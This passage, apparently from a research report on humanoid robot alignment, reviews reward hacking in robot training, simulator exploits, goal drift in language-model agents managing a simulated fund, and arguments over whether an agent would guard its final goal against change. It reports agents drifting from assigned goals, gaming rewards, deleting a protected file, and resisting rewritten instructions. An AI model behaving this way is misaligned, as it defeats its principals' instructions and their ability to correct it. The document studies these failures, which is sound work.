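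The leg-lift motion was impossible. It stayed within every joint limit, but with the leg raised the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied it exactly would topple. The reward favoured staying close to the motion and heavily penalised falls, so the policy learned a similar but safe movement with both feet down. Bora made seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a lift. This was a mistake in the specification, because no policy could have received the full reward by lifting the leg as shown.

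Tilting the support leg by 20° moved the centre of mass almost over the foot. When Bora replayed the repaired motion without learned corrections, the raised foot stayed clear of the ground throughout. Bora therefore proposes adding the motion directly to the joint targets, so that the policy only has to learn corrections to it.

Some of the evaluation was misleading too. During training, an algorithm of this kind adds random noise to the actions so that the policy tries new movements. The measured foot height reached 61–69% of its target with this noise, but the policy didn't lift the foot at all when the noise was switched off. The noise had been tipping a weight-bearing foot onto its toe, which raised the point Bora was measuring.

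The most surprising result came from a test of how well the robot withstood being pushed. According to the test, a 0.5 m/s push from one side toppled 88% of the walking robots, but a 2.0 m/s push from the same side toppled only 50%. Bora had reset all the simulated copies together and pushed them after the same delay, so every robot was at the same point in its stride. A badly timed gentle push can be worse than a well-timed hard one. Adding more copies would only have measured that one moment more precisely. Bora then pushed each copy at a random time within a one-second window, longer than a full step cycle, and the expected order appeared:

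| Push | Fell while walking | Fell while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Another script reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, although it was meant to support a claim about every direction. When pushed in one of the other directions, 38% of the robots fell. These testing errors did not change the robot's behaviour but would have made any forecast based on them unreliable. Bora groups them with reward hacking because in each case the developer trusted a number that did not measure what it was meant to. This stretches the term, but the proposed checks take few resources and need no extra training.

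### What a recovery reward leaves out

HoST's policy can't adjust to a person nearby because it senses only the robot's own body. The published reward has no term for people either. One term penalises the feet for catching on their surroundings, but its weight is zero when the robot gets up from flat ground. In training, an arm swing that would have hit a bystander therefore incurred only the general penalties on speed and effort. Limiting the size of the actions probably makes a blow less violent, but Huang and colleagues introduced the limit to make the motion practical on real hardware. They acknowledge that the robot sometimes collided with its surroundings in outdoor tests, for instance when standing up from a seat, and suggest adding sensors.

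A reward of this kind fits Chen's explanation of the G1 that thrashed after a fall, though nobody has shown which controller that robot was running. HoST's sensing isn't unusual. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) notes that the few earlier policies handling both the fall and the recovery typically sensed little or nothing of their surroundings. Its own policy adds vision to handle uneven terrain, which is a different problem from recognising a person.

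Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, trained a newer recovery policy for the G1 to get up from under an obstacle, which the simulator represented as a flat plate. HoST, which they tested without retraining, stood up in 98.7% of simulated trials on open ground but only 59.8% under a plate that could move up but not sideways. The new policy succeeded in 88.5% of trials under the same plate. On a physical G1, it succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts under tables, boards and other objects. It did worst with a board on a ladder, succeeding in 7 of 29 attempts, partly because a rung could trap the robot's forearm.

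Lu and colleagues closed one obvious loophole. Their reward pays for uncovering more of the body than at any earlier point in the attempt, so the robot can't collect it repeatedly by moving out from under the plate and back again. They also penalise forces on the plate above 300 N. With $F$ as the force in newtons, the cost per step is

$$0.03\left(\frac{\max(F-300,\,0)}{300}\right)^2.$$

The penalty for pushing with 600 N, about the weight of a 61 kg person, is 0.03 per step, while the reward for a completed escape is 0.60 per step. That may be reasonable when the obstacle is a board, but the trained policy doesn't sense what is above it and has learned to push obstacles aside when that helps. The robot might therefore push away a person leaning over to hold it down, as it would a board. Nobody seems to have tested this.

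Putting a person in the simulator doesn't solve the problem unless the reward penalises hurting them heavily enough. *A Bird's-Eye View* includes a simulated assistive robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 N, roughly the weight of 300 kg. A separate reward based on human preferences gave the policy a poor score, so the danger was measurable, but the benchmark's reward gave it too little weight.

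### Movements that work only in simulation

Even with a good reward, a policy can learn to exploit errors in simulated physics. If the simulated motors respond faster than real ones, a policy rewarded for throwing distance may learn a throw that depends on the extra speed. This policy does the requested task in the simulator but can't do it on the robot. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, call this reward hacking, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists simulator bugs separately. Separating simulator bugs from reward hacking is more useful, because changing the reward won't correct the simulated motors.

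The motors are a likely source of such errors. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes most of the mismatch between simulated and real legged robots to motor behaviour and communication delays, with inaccurate simulation of ground contact as a further cause. HoST is consistent with this, since its real joints moved at noticeably different speeds from the simulated ones, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the torques differed.

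Fey and colleagues worked with an arm mounted on a Unitree B2, a four-legged robot. The arm's compact gears have friction and lag that are hard to model, and it has no torque sensors to measure them. The researchers first sent varied torque commands to the real motors and recorded how the joints moved. They then trained a small network to make the simulator reproduce those recordings. It takes the last 100 milliseconds of position and velocity errors for a joint and outputs a correction $\delta\tau$ to the simulated torque:

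$$\min_{\pi}\ \big\| f_{\text{real}}(s,\tau) - f_{\text{sim}}(s,\tau+\delta\tau)\big\|, \qquad \delta\tau = \pi(e),$$

where $f_{\text{real}}$ and $f_{\text{sim}}$ give the next state of the real and simulated joint, and $e$ is the recent history of errors. Nobody knows the right correction in advance, so the network learns by trial and error, with a reward for matching the recorded joint positions. The policy for the athletic task then trains in the corrected simulator.

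To test the correction, the researchers fixed the arm to a base and trained throwing policies in six versions of the simulator. The policy from the uncorrected version strayed so far on the real arm that it failed to throw the ball. Randomising the motor properties also produced unstable behaviour. The corrected simulator gave the longest real throws and the smallest difference between simulated and real distance. With the arm back on its legged base, the robot threw a 100 g ball about 20 m, slightly further than in simulation. It also lifted a 10-pound dumbbell and held it for more than five seconds, although simple arm movements couldn't lift even a 5-pound one. It pulled a cart 10 m against 113 N of friction, but moved a heavier one, which needed 230 N, only about half a metre.

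These results are good evidence that better motor models make behaviour more predictable, although the robot wasn't a humanoid. They also show the limits of correcting only one part of a simulator. The simulator didn't model the strength of the metal, and during development the athletic movements broke two of the arm's links and slightly bent a third, so the researchers had to reinforce it.

Events missing from the simulation can matter as much as wrong physics. Bora first trained a policy with the robot's arms held in a fixed position. When one arm was later held out sideways, the robot fell within about two seconds, because the policy had never been trained with the extra load this put on the hip. Moving the arms during training and giving the policy their positions fixed the problem.

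A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts a robot's next state, in place of equations of motion. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained such networks on 200 seconds of recorded walking by ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Policies trained inside them fell in all 80 test episodes in an ordinary physics simulator, although the learned simulators had predicted falls in at most 0.2% of episodes. The recording included no falls for the networks to learn from, and training had led the policies into states far from any it contained.

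A broader data set of 6 million steps produced another kind of failure, in which the reward hacking came from a safeguard against simulator errors. To keep the policy in familiar states, the reward includes a penalty when several predictions of the next state disagree. This penalty came to outweigh any reward the policy could get by walking, so the policy learned to end each attempt at once, and the simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to one.

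A more accurate simulator did not reliably produce a better policy either. Singh further trained a working learned simulator on new data and tested 18 resulting copies. All of them predicted the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead better than the original, but 13 produced failing policies. Running a policy that was already known to walk in each copy was a better guide to whether that copy would produce a working policy. Singh's early scoring also ranked two simulators third and fourth of nine even though their policies just stood still, the same kind of mistake as Bora's gate. The study used short training runs and a physics model that Singh built, with no hardware, so it is stronger evidence that these failures are possible than that they are common.

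### Many terms, few terms or human motion

Developers can respond to reward hacking by adding a reward term for every loophole. Bora argues that every driven joint should appear in the reward, and HoST comes close to this. But developers can add terms only for problems they foresee, and each new weight affects the balance of the others. Seo and colleagues report that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms and are difficult to tune. Their own walking reward has fewer than ten. The robot earns reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet properly and not falling, and loses it for extreme poses, awkward feet, leaning and abrupt actions.

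A short reward can still follow Bora's rule, because a single penalty for leaving the default pose can cover every joint, including the waist. What a reward omits probably matters more than how many terms it has. Seo and colleagues show that their policies train quickly and run on real robots, but the study doesn't count unwanted behaviours, so it can't establish that shorter rewards lead to fewer surprises. Using language models to design the reward doesn't remove the difficulty either. The methods in *A Bird's-Eye View* improved scores on HumanoidBench, but none consistently produced both success and natural movement.

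The other main option is to reward the robot for tracking recorded human motion, as Figure did for Helix 02's System 0. Fey and colleagues explain that this gives the policy fewer ways to exploit the simulator, because it has to stay near the reference at every moment. Human recordings also tend to be roughly feasible for a human-shaped robot, unlike Bora's hand-written leg lift. The drawback is that the robot needs a good reference for each skill and may miss a better way of doing it. In simulated throws, Fey and colleagues' policy threw much further once they let it depart from its reference to pursue distance, but that freedom again makes the result depend on an accurate simulator. Lu and colleagues try to get some of the benefits of both approaches. They use a score for human-like movement to scale the rewards for getting up, but leave the robot free to find its own way out from under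 the obstacle.

Tracking makes a robot's movements easiest to anticipate, because people can watch the reference motion beforehand. But the reward for a well-tracked kick is the same whether or not a child is standing in front of the robot. To change that, developers would have to include people in the simulator and the reward, and give some layer of the robot a way to detect them.

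## Goal drift during a long task

Developers choose the demonstrations and rewards before a robot starts work. But a robot can start a job with the right goal and drift from it before finishing, even though its trained networks have not changed.

The planner is the layer most exposed to this kind of drift, because its input can include a history of the task so far. For a planner built on a language model, the choice of step $s_t$ follows a distribution

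$$p_\theta(s_t \mid g, h_t, o_t),$$

where $g$ is the instruction, $h_t$ the history, $o_t$ the current observation and $\theta$ the trained numbers in the network. During a task $\theta$ and $g$ stay the same, but $h_t$ grows with every step, and anything in it can affect the next choice. A policy without memory can't drift in this way, because it responds only to the current observation and subgoal. It will, however, carry out the subgoals of a planner that has drifted.

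### How a planner can leave its goal

Suppose somebody asks a humanoid to get the guest room ready. The sheets are dirty, so the planner starts a wash. The basket also contains other clothes that need sorting. Forty steps later, the history contains one sentence about a guest room and a long record of sorting, loading and folding. Language models learn to continue a text in a way that fits what came before, so the planner's most likely next step may be more laundry.

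Washing the sheets was an instrumental step, useful only because it helped to prepare the room. Some researchers call it intrinsification when a system adopts such a step as a lasting aim. The planner can also lose the instruction altogether if its software shortens the history to save space. Or the instruction may remain in the history but influence the planner less than recent events do, such as a child asking for his socks.

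Not every change of goal is drift. If the owner says dinner has to come first, the robot should leave the guest room and cook. A test for drift therefore needs a clear record of what the planner was supposed to be doing at each moment, which is easier to keep in a simulated office than in a home.

### Four models managing a fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each quarter, the model received a budget and a list of shares, and could look up the companies' carbon emissions. Its instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. The polluting companies grew much faster, so the model couldn't do both.

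For 30 quarters, the agent also received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that green investments were hurting its retirees. No message told the agent to change its goal. Appeals to helpfulness, such as the one about pensions, caused more drift than blunt demands.

They scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into shares matching its goal, the score is

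$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{run}}).$$

An agent that invested 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

All four models drifted when given a short statement of the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was to cut emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell significantly in every case with a longer statement, which described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other. But the baseline runs always used this longer statement, so some of the high scores may reflect the vagueness of the short one, which had no instruction to disregard emissions, rather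 than drift over time.

A second experiment is closer to the laundry example. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund held $5 billion. It then had to notice that it had reached this target, buy only clean shares and sell the polluting ones. Here the researchers also scored drift through inaction, which was the proportion of the final portfolio still in polluting companies minus the baseline proportion.

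GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit, even without any emails or articles pushing it that way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through its purchases in 240 runs. It drifted slightly through inaction, but only in the hardest conditions, which included a 64-quarter profit phase and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes). Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through purchases. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares after the switch, but kept more of the wrong ones the longer the profit phase had lasted.

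### Length or repetition

Arike and colleagues then tested whether a longer profit phase made drift worse because it left the instruction further back in the text. They replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell, so the instruction's distance alone explains little of the effect.

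The other possibility was that the agents were copying a pattern, because after dozens of quarters their context was full of examples of buying polluting shares. To test this, the researchers replaced the agents' own messages and tool use in the profit phase with random strings and left the incoming messages in place. Drift increased with the number of these nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected.

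This supports pattern-matching only weakly. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive". The score is also hard to interpret here, because an agent that copies nonsense can't use the trading tools and so receives a high drift score even though it isn't pursuing any other goal.

They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to drift when it continued one produced by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant either, but they raised the question of whether continuing another model's work could cause a model to drift.

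### Drift inherited from a weaker model

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for goal drift in the same trading simulation. When told to maximise profit, all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift through 30 quarters of pressure, but GPT-4o mini again drifted.

The researchers then took one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 more quarters. The instructions still set profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, mostly identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued the goal.

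In another version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal of cutting emissions and 10 more after it should have switched to profit. One of several newer models then took over for 10 quarters. Most of these models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares left over from the temporary goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use the whole budget. The models could also have kept their goal but failed to finish the job.

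The researchers also tested whether models would follow a change of instructions. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make emissions the goal. The table shows which models consistently followed their instructions.

| Model | Kept the goal after taking over a drifted run | Recovered fully after the 32-quarter temporary goal | Adopted the rewritten goal |
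|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

Models that followed their original instructions when a user's message openly contradicted them did not always resist drift. Both GPT-5 models followed the original instructions in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to inheriting drift.

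The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. In this task, most of the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. A drift score measures only how far an agent has departed from its assignment, and many people would prefer the "drifted" behaviour in this case. The trading experiments used ten random seeds each and the emergency room five, and the first takeover test used a single history. These experiments show that models that resist direct pressure can still inherit drift, but not how often this happens.

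Inherited goal drift could matter for robots if a small onboard model passes a difficult job to a larger one, or if an update replaces the planner during a job. In either case, the new planner would receive a history it didn't produce.

### Losing the goal or losing its object

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) argues that goal drift covers at least two separate failures. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from later contexts, so the system stops acting on it. In binding drift, the intention and the object are both still in the context, but the system has lost the link between them.

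Suppose somebody asks a robot to wash the glasses and throw away the chipped one. If the robot washes all the glasses, puts them in the cupboard and stops, it has lost the commitment to throw one away. If it remembers to throw one away but picks a sound glass, it has lost the binding between "the chipped one" and a particular glass. Repeating "throw away the chipped glass" might help in the first case. In the second, the robot needs a record of which glass is chipped and where it is now.

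Arjmandi tested the distinction on an agent playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. The language model could only propose goals, hypotheses and actions, while ordinary code kept the records and the plan. The agent abandoned the plan on none of the scored steps when the stored plan was available, and on all of them when it was not. It made no binding errors in either case.

The jump from 0 to 100% is partly a result of how it was measured. When the stored plan was switched off, the code still worked out what the plan would have been and scored the agent against it, without showing it to the agent. An agent that doesn't follow a plan it can't see hasn't necessarily lost its goal. The result also comes from one game, with three runs per condition, and one of the three runs without the plan produced no score. The agent didn't complete any level in the study's 52 runs. The experiment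 also produced no binding drift, because the code checked which object each action had hit. The distinction between the two kinds of drift is useful for diagnosing a robot's mistakes, but this study is weak evidence about how often either occurs.

### What tests with simulated robots measure

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing drift in a robot's planner. The planner directs one to three simulated robots by calling skills such as "take", "put" and "press". The simulator handles vision and movement, so failures in undisturbed runs come mainly from the planner's decisions. In other runs, users change the rules or interrupt a job that the planner must later resume.

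OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 73.5% of the undisturbed missions with one robot and 74.3% of those with several. After interruptions in the missions with several robots, it resumed the suspended work in 12 of 21 cases. Qwen3-4B, a small model the researchers had fine-tuned on similar tasks, resumed it in none of 12. Its overall success rate fell from 72.7% on the shortest missions to 21.9% on the longest, which required 66 to 90 successful skills.

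A robot that never goes back to a suspended delivery has dropped a commitment, which fits the definition of drift if another goal has replaced it. But these scores don't show whether that happened. Between 61% and 65% of the failures ended with the planner replying in words when it should have acted, or making no progress. Bernat and colleagues consider this consistent with lost commitments, but a confused planner could fail in the same way.

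*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured something better described as forgetting than as goal drift. It gave models a history of activity in a simulated home, then set a new task that depended on that history. In one example, a book moves from the bed to a box and then to a desk, and the agent fails if it goes back to the bed. The agent has no earlier goal to drift from, because it gets the task after the history. The mistake is closer to a loss of binding, since the agent still tries to fetch the book but acts on an outdated location.

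The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 64.2% of these tasks on average. In a sample of 400 failures by GPT-5.4-mini, 61.3% began when the model acted on a belief that its own history contradicted. The models normally received the history as text with only the latest image, so the test doesn't show how well they would remember what they had seen. Adding as many earlier images as would fit lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success from 36.6% to 26.2%.

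*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. In one category, "catastrophic forgetting", a constraint is still in the context but no longer affects what the agent does. The term usually means the loss of old skills through new training. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is told not to change sensitive system files and later runs a script that deletes one.

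This category describes a form of drift. The others include planning errors, misread instructions and failures to notice a change in the surroundings, as when a robot keeps dropping a block and carries on without looking again. Success on the robot tasks fell steeply when the researchers made them even slightly longer, but that drop includes failures from all seven categories, so it can't be used as a rate of goal drift.

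The strongest evidence of drift therefore comes from software agents, and applying it to humanoids is an inference. There is good reason to expect some drift in humanoids too, because a humanoid's planner may be the same kind of language model with a similar growing history. But a robot in a home also sees the unmade bed, which could prompt it to return to the original task. Many of its jobs are also short. Figure's dishwasher demonstration lasted four minutes, whereas the trading agents made decisions over dozens of simulated quarters under persistent pressure to change course.

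### Reminders, records and checks

The easiest remedy is to state the goal more firmly. This nearly eliminated drift in Arike and colleagues' first experiment but was not enough when the agents had to stop one activity and start another. Menon and colleagues found that spelling out what to do with existing shares helped GPT-5-mini considerably, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. In both studies the stronger wording appeared at the beginning, so neither tested having software repeat the goal every few steps. Repetition might help a planner that has lost track of its goal, but it would do less for one that can state the goal and still fails to act on it. A fixed reminder could also do harm if the owner has since changed the request.

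An external record can track such changes. It might list the guest room as unfinished, the wash as a step towards it and dinner as the current priority. Bernat and colleagues tested this idea with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model did better when the test software gave it an accurate list of finished and remaining goals. When a second copy of the model wrote the record, either as a paragraph or as a structured list, the results were worse than with no separate record. The planner couldn't recover information that the record left out.

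Discarding old history is no substitute. On undisturbed missions, gpt-oss-20b's success rate fell from 5.7% with the full history to 3.0% with the last 32 messages and 1.0% with the last 8. Records of the surroundings can also help. Liang and colleagues built a memory system that stores places, events and scenes separately, and it raised GPT-5.4-mini's average success rate from 35.3% to 58.9%. The system gave the model better information about where things were, which may prevent binding errors but wouldn't remind a robot of a job it had dropped.

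The best evidence from a physical robot comes from Galanti and colleagues' planner. It records the subgoals it has tried, what the gripper is holding and which objects it has placed. After each grasp, it checks the gripper's width and an image from a wrist camera. If the gripper is empty, the planner treats the step as a failure and tries again, even if the lower-level software reported success. Over 30 tabletop tasks with five trials each, the Franka arm succeeded in 97.3% of trials with this planner and 16.7% when the VLA received the full instruction directly. Two of the tasks tested memory, including one in which the arm had to restore a scene after somebody had rearranged it out of view.

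The comparison changes planning, records, checks and retries at once, so it doesn't show how much the record or the checks contributed. It also doesn't measure drift, because the VLA had mostly failed to follow these instructions in the first place. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can miss a poor grasp when an object hides it from the camera, and that the planner may then build on a failed step.

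A robot can also pass a check on every step while drifting from its goal. In the guest room example, every wash could finish properly and every shirt could end up neatly folded. To catch the drift, the robot would have to compare the state of the house with the original request, both before starting another load and before ending the task.

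## Goal change through further learning

A planner can drift during a long task while its trained parameters, $\theta$, stay the same. Further training changes $\theta$, so any resulting change in the robot's goals carries over into every later task. An update meant only to add a skill, such as ironing, can also alter what the robot does when somebody asks for a chore it already knew.

### New motives and new categories

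In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) describe two ways learning can accidentally change what an agent pursues. In motivation drift, the agent comes to value different things, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent keeps its goal but changes the categories it uses to apply that goal.

Motivation drift can start from the way reward learning gives value to the steps that lead to a reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for a clean table, and usually picks up a cloth ten steps earlier. If each step of delay discounts the reward by a factor of 0.95, the robot learns to value holding the cloth at $0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$. In standard reinforcement learning, this value is only a prediction of later reward, and it falls if cloths stop leading to clean tables. But if the system starts to treat the prediction as a reward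 in itself, picking up cloths becomes rewarding even when every table is clean. Herd and colleagues think people work somewhat like this, which would explain how they can come to pursue money for its own sake.

Their example of representation drift is a person who decides that "pets" should include cows, and so starts protecting them too. For a robot, we can write the category as a function $c_\theta(x)$ that returns 1 if object $x$ counts as a pet. The rule "keep clear of anything with $c_\theta(x) = 1$" can stay the same while training changes $\theta$, and therefore which animals the rule covers. A shrinking category would be more dangerous here than a growing one. If the new training data contained only cats and dogs, the robot might stop keeping clear of a tortoise.

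Fixing an agent's goal and forbidding it to value anything else for its own sake would guard against motivation drift, but Herd and colleagues argue that it makes representation drift worse, because everything then depends on how the agent interprets one fixed description. Such an agent would also lack some protection that people have. People can come to value new things for their own sake, which lets their goals change but also keeps those goals from collapsing when a belief changes. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons, for example, may keep helping after losing their faith because they now value helping in itself. Instructing the agent to check with a person first doesn't solve the problem, since the agent has to interpret that instruction too.

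The chapter reports no experiment and concerns future systems smarter than people. It also assumes that part of the agent assigns worth to actions, which a VLA trained by imitation doesn't obviously have. Representation drift has a closer counterpart in current robots. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that as a VLA learns new tasks in LIBERO, the match between its images, instructions and actions gradually drifts, and identifies this as a key cause of lost performance. The measurement comes from a simulated arm and doesn't show a category widening or shrinking as in the "pets" example.

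### Robots that set their own goals

Some researchers want robots to generate their own goals. An open-ended learning robot explores without an assigned task, so that it already has useful skills when someone gives it one. It is rewarded for learning itself, for instance for encountering something new, finding that its predictions were wrong, or getting better at a skill. Such a robot may spend its time on things no user needs. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, add that it might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room.

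Their remedy is the Purpose framework. A purpose is what the designer or user wants, stated generally enough to apply in any setting, such as having fruit sorted into containers. The robot holds its own version of each purpose, called a need if the designer built it in, such as keeping the battery charged, and a mission if the robot learned it. The robot then works out what the purpose requires in its current room, perhaps apples in one bowl and pears in another. Robot and user are aligned on a purpose if their versions pick out the same states of the room, a condition that representation drift would break.

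Each outcome has a utility, which is positive for desired outcomes and can be negative for undesired ones, such as hurting somebody. The robot may also create instrumental missions, for outcomes that matter only because they help with something else. For example, it might learn to open doors so that it can reach the person it is supposed to visit. The framework constrains these self-generated goals by requiring each one to support a need or mission the robot already has.

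The constraint rules out aimless curiosity, unless the designer has built curiosity in as a need. It rules out little else. For example, if the containers are in the forbidden room, entering it supports sorting fruit, so the robot also needs the negative utilities. The constraint concerns why the robot creates a mission, so the robot would need a further rule to drop the mission once that reason no longer applies.

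When purposes compete, one option is a strict ranking in which safety comes before any task. Another is a weighted sum,

$$U = \sum_i \pi_i\, u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of the situation for purpose $i$ and $\pi_i$ is that purpose's priority. Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the sum with an imagined robot that visits a person by day and has to recharge. The visit has priority 10 and charging has priority 2, and the robot risks running its battery flat. The user then lowers the visit to 5 and gives a negative utility to approaching the person at night.

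Such a fix depends heavily on the numbers. If a visit has a utility of 1, charging takes priority only when its utility exceeds 5 under the first setting, or 2.5 under the second. A safety purpose in a weighted sum also depends on the numbers, because a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. Ranking safety strictly above other purposes prevents that, but only for hazards the robot recognises.

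*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) tried part of the idea on a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper. The user states a purpose aloud, and a language model identifies the relevant objects in the scene. The study reports potential advantages over undirected exploration in learning what users need. This is evidence about wasted effort, but the study doesn't test whether a robot keeps to its purpose over months of learning, or whether the constraint on new missions holds. ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots*, a project built on the same framework, plans demonstrators in farming and food, educational entertainment, and industry or retail.

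### Would a capable agent protect its goal?

The agent does not choose the changes described so far. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that can control its own goals would ever choose to change its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that it would not. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and tries to refute it.

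The argument begins with an agent that chooses whichever action $a$ has the highest expected value by its present goal:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(w) \mid a\,],$$

where $w$ is the resulting state of the world and $U$ scores it. Let $U$ reward a tidy house, and let the agent consider replacing it with $U'$, which rewards a fine garden. The agent predicts that after the change it will garden while the house gets dirty. It scores that future with $U$, since $U$ is the only standard it has, and rejects the change. If the agent became far more intelligent, it would predict the result better and reject it for the same reason. Bostrom draws the alarming conclusion that an AI told to make paper clips might turn everything it could reach into paper clips. The hopeful version is that an AI with a good goal would stay loyal to it.

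This assumes that the agent has a definite final goal, that it judges a change by its present goal rather than by the reward it will receive afterwards, and that learning about the world does not change the goal. The second assumption fails for some designs. Herd and colleagues compare two agents offered a device that would give them constant bliss. One judges the device by whether its current goals would be achieved, and refuses it. The other maximises its future reward, so it accepts and deliberately abandons its goals, which they call motivation hacking. An agent could in principle avoid this by judging every step by the states of the world it predicts, but that takes far more computation than learning which situations tend to bring reward.

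Totschnig disputes the third assumption. He first sets aside two objections that he thinks his opponents can answer. The first is that people reorient their lives, to which opponents can reply that people may do so only because evolution gave them no single final goal. The second is that a fixation on paper clips looks stupid, to which they can reply that it may look stupid only by human standards.

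His own argument has two parts, and the first is about meaning. An agent interprets its goal using its understanding of the world, so learning can change what the goal means to it. An agent making paper clips, for example, might decide that a bent piece of wire no longer counts as one when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it, which would give the agent a reason to stop early. Technical wording doesn't settle such questions permanently. The metre has been defined since 1983 in terms of light, vacuum and seconds, but those terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. A modern chemist given an order that mentioned phlogiston, a substance eighteenth-century chemists believed in, would have to decide how to interpret it.

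This is another case of representation drift, for which Totschnig cites Herd and colleagues. It is a good reason not to expect a written goal to keep its practical meaning. It is weaker as a refutation of Bostrom, because he accepts that an AI's worldview may go through upheavals, and an agent that foresaw them would have reason to guard its present interpretation of the goal. Totschnig concedes that the amount of change is speculative.

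The second part of Totschnig's argument is about validity, and he considers it incontrovertible. A general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal is binding only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt goals that seem valid to it and drop the rest. But this assumes that an agent would give up a goal because it saw no justification for it. A system could understand human reasoning about justification perfectly, predict what people would say about its goal, and still choose actions with the old $U$. Totschnig needs to explain why understanding must affect choice, and his opponents will say that this is the human trait he shouldn't assume.

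Neither side's argument applies directly to a humanoid on sale today. Totschnig says that current systems have a limited model of the world that stays fixed while they operate, so their goals can stay fixed too. A policy trained by imitation also lacks an explicit $U$ and cannot control whether a developer retrains it. Its behaviour can change without any agent approving the change.

### What robot arms forget

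Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses old tasks as it learns new ones. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured it on physical PiPER-X arms. They fine-tuned π0.5 on five single-arm tasks, one after another, with 500 demonstrations each, and separately on five two-arm tasks with 300 each. The tasks included stacking, hanging and folding clothes. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give credit for partial progress, so they aren't success rates.

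| How π0.5 learned the five tasks | Average score, one arm | Average score, two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One after another, new data only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with some old data mixed in | 97.2 | 97.2 |

With new data only, the single-arm policy ended with 20 on the first task, 0 on the second and 85 on the last. Zhu and colleagues summarise the loss as backward transfer, which is the average change in the scores on the earlier tasks. If $b_j$ is the score on task $j$ just after the policy learned it, and $e_j$ is the score on the same task at the end, then for five tasks

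$$\text{BWT} = \frac{(e_1 - b_1) + (e_2 - b_2) + (e_3 - b_3) + (e_4 - b_4)}{4}.$$

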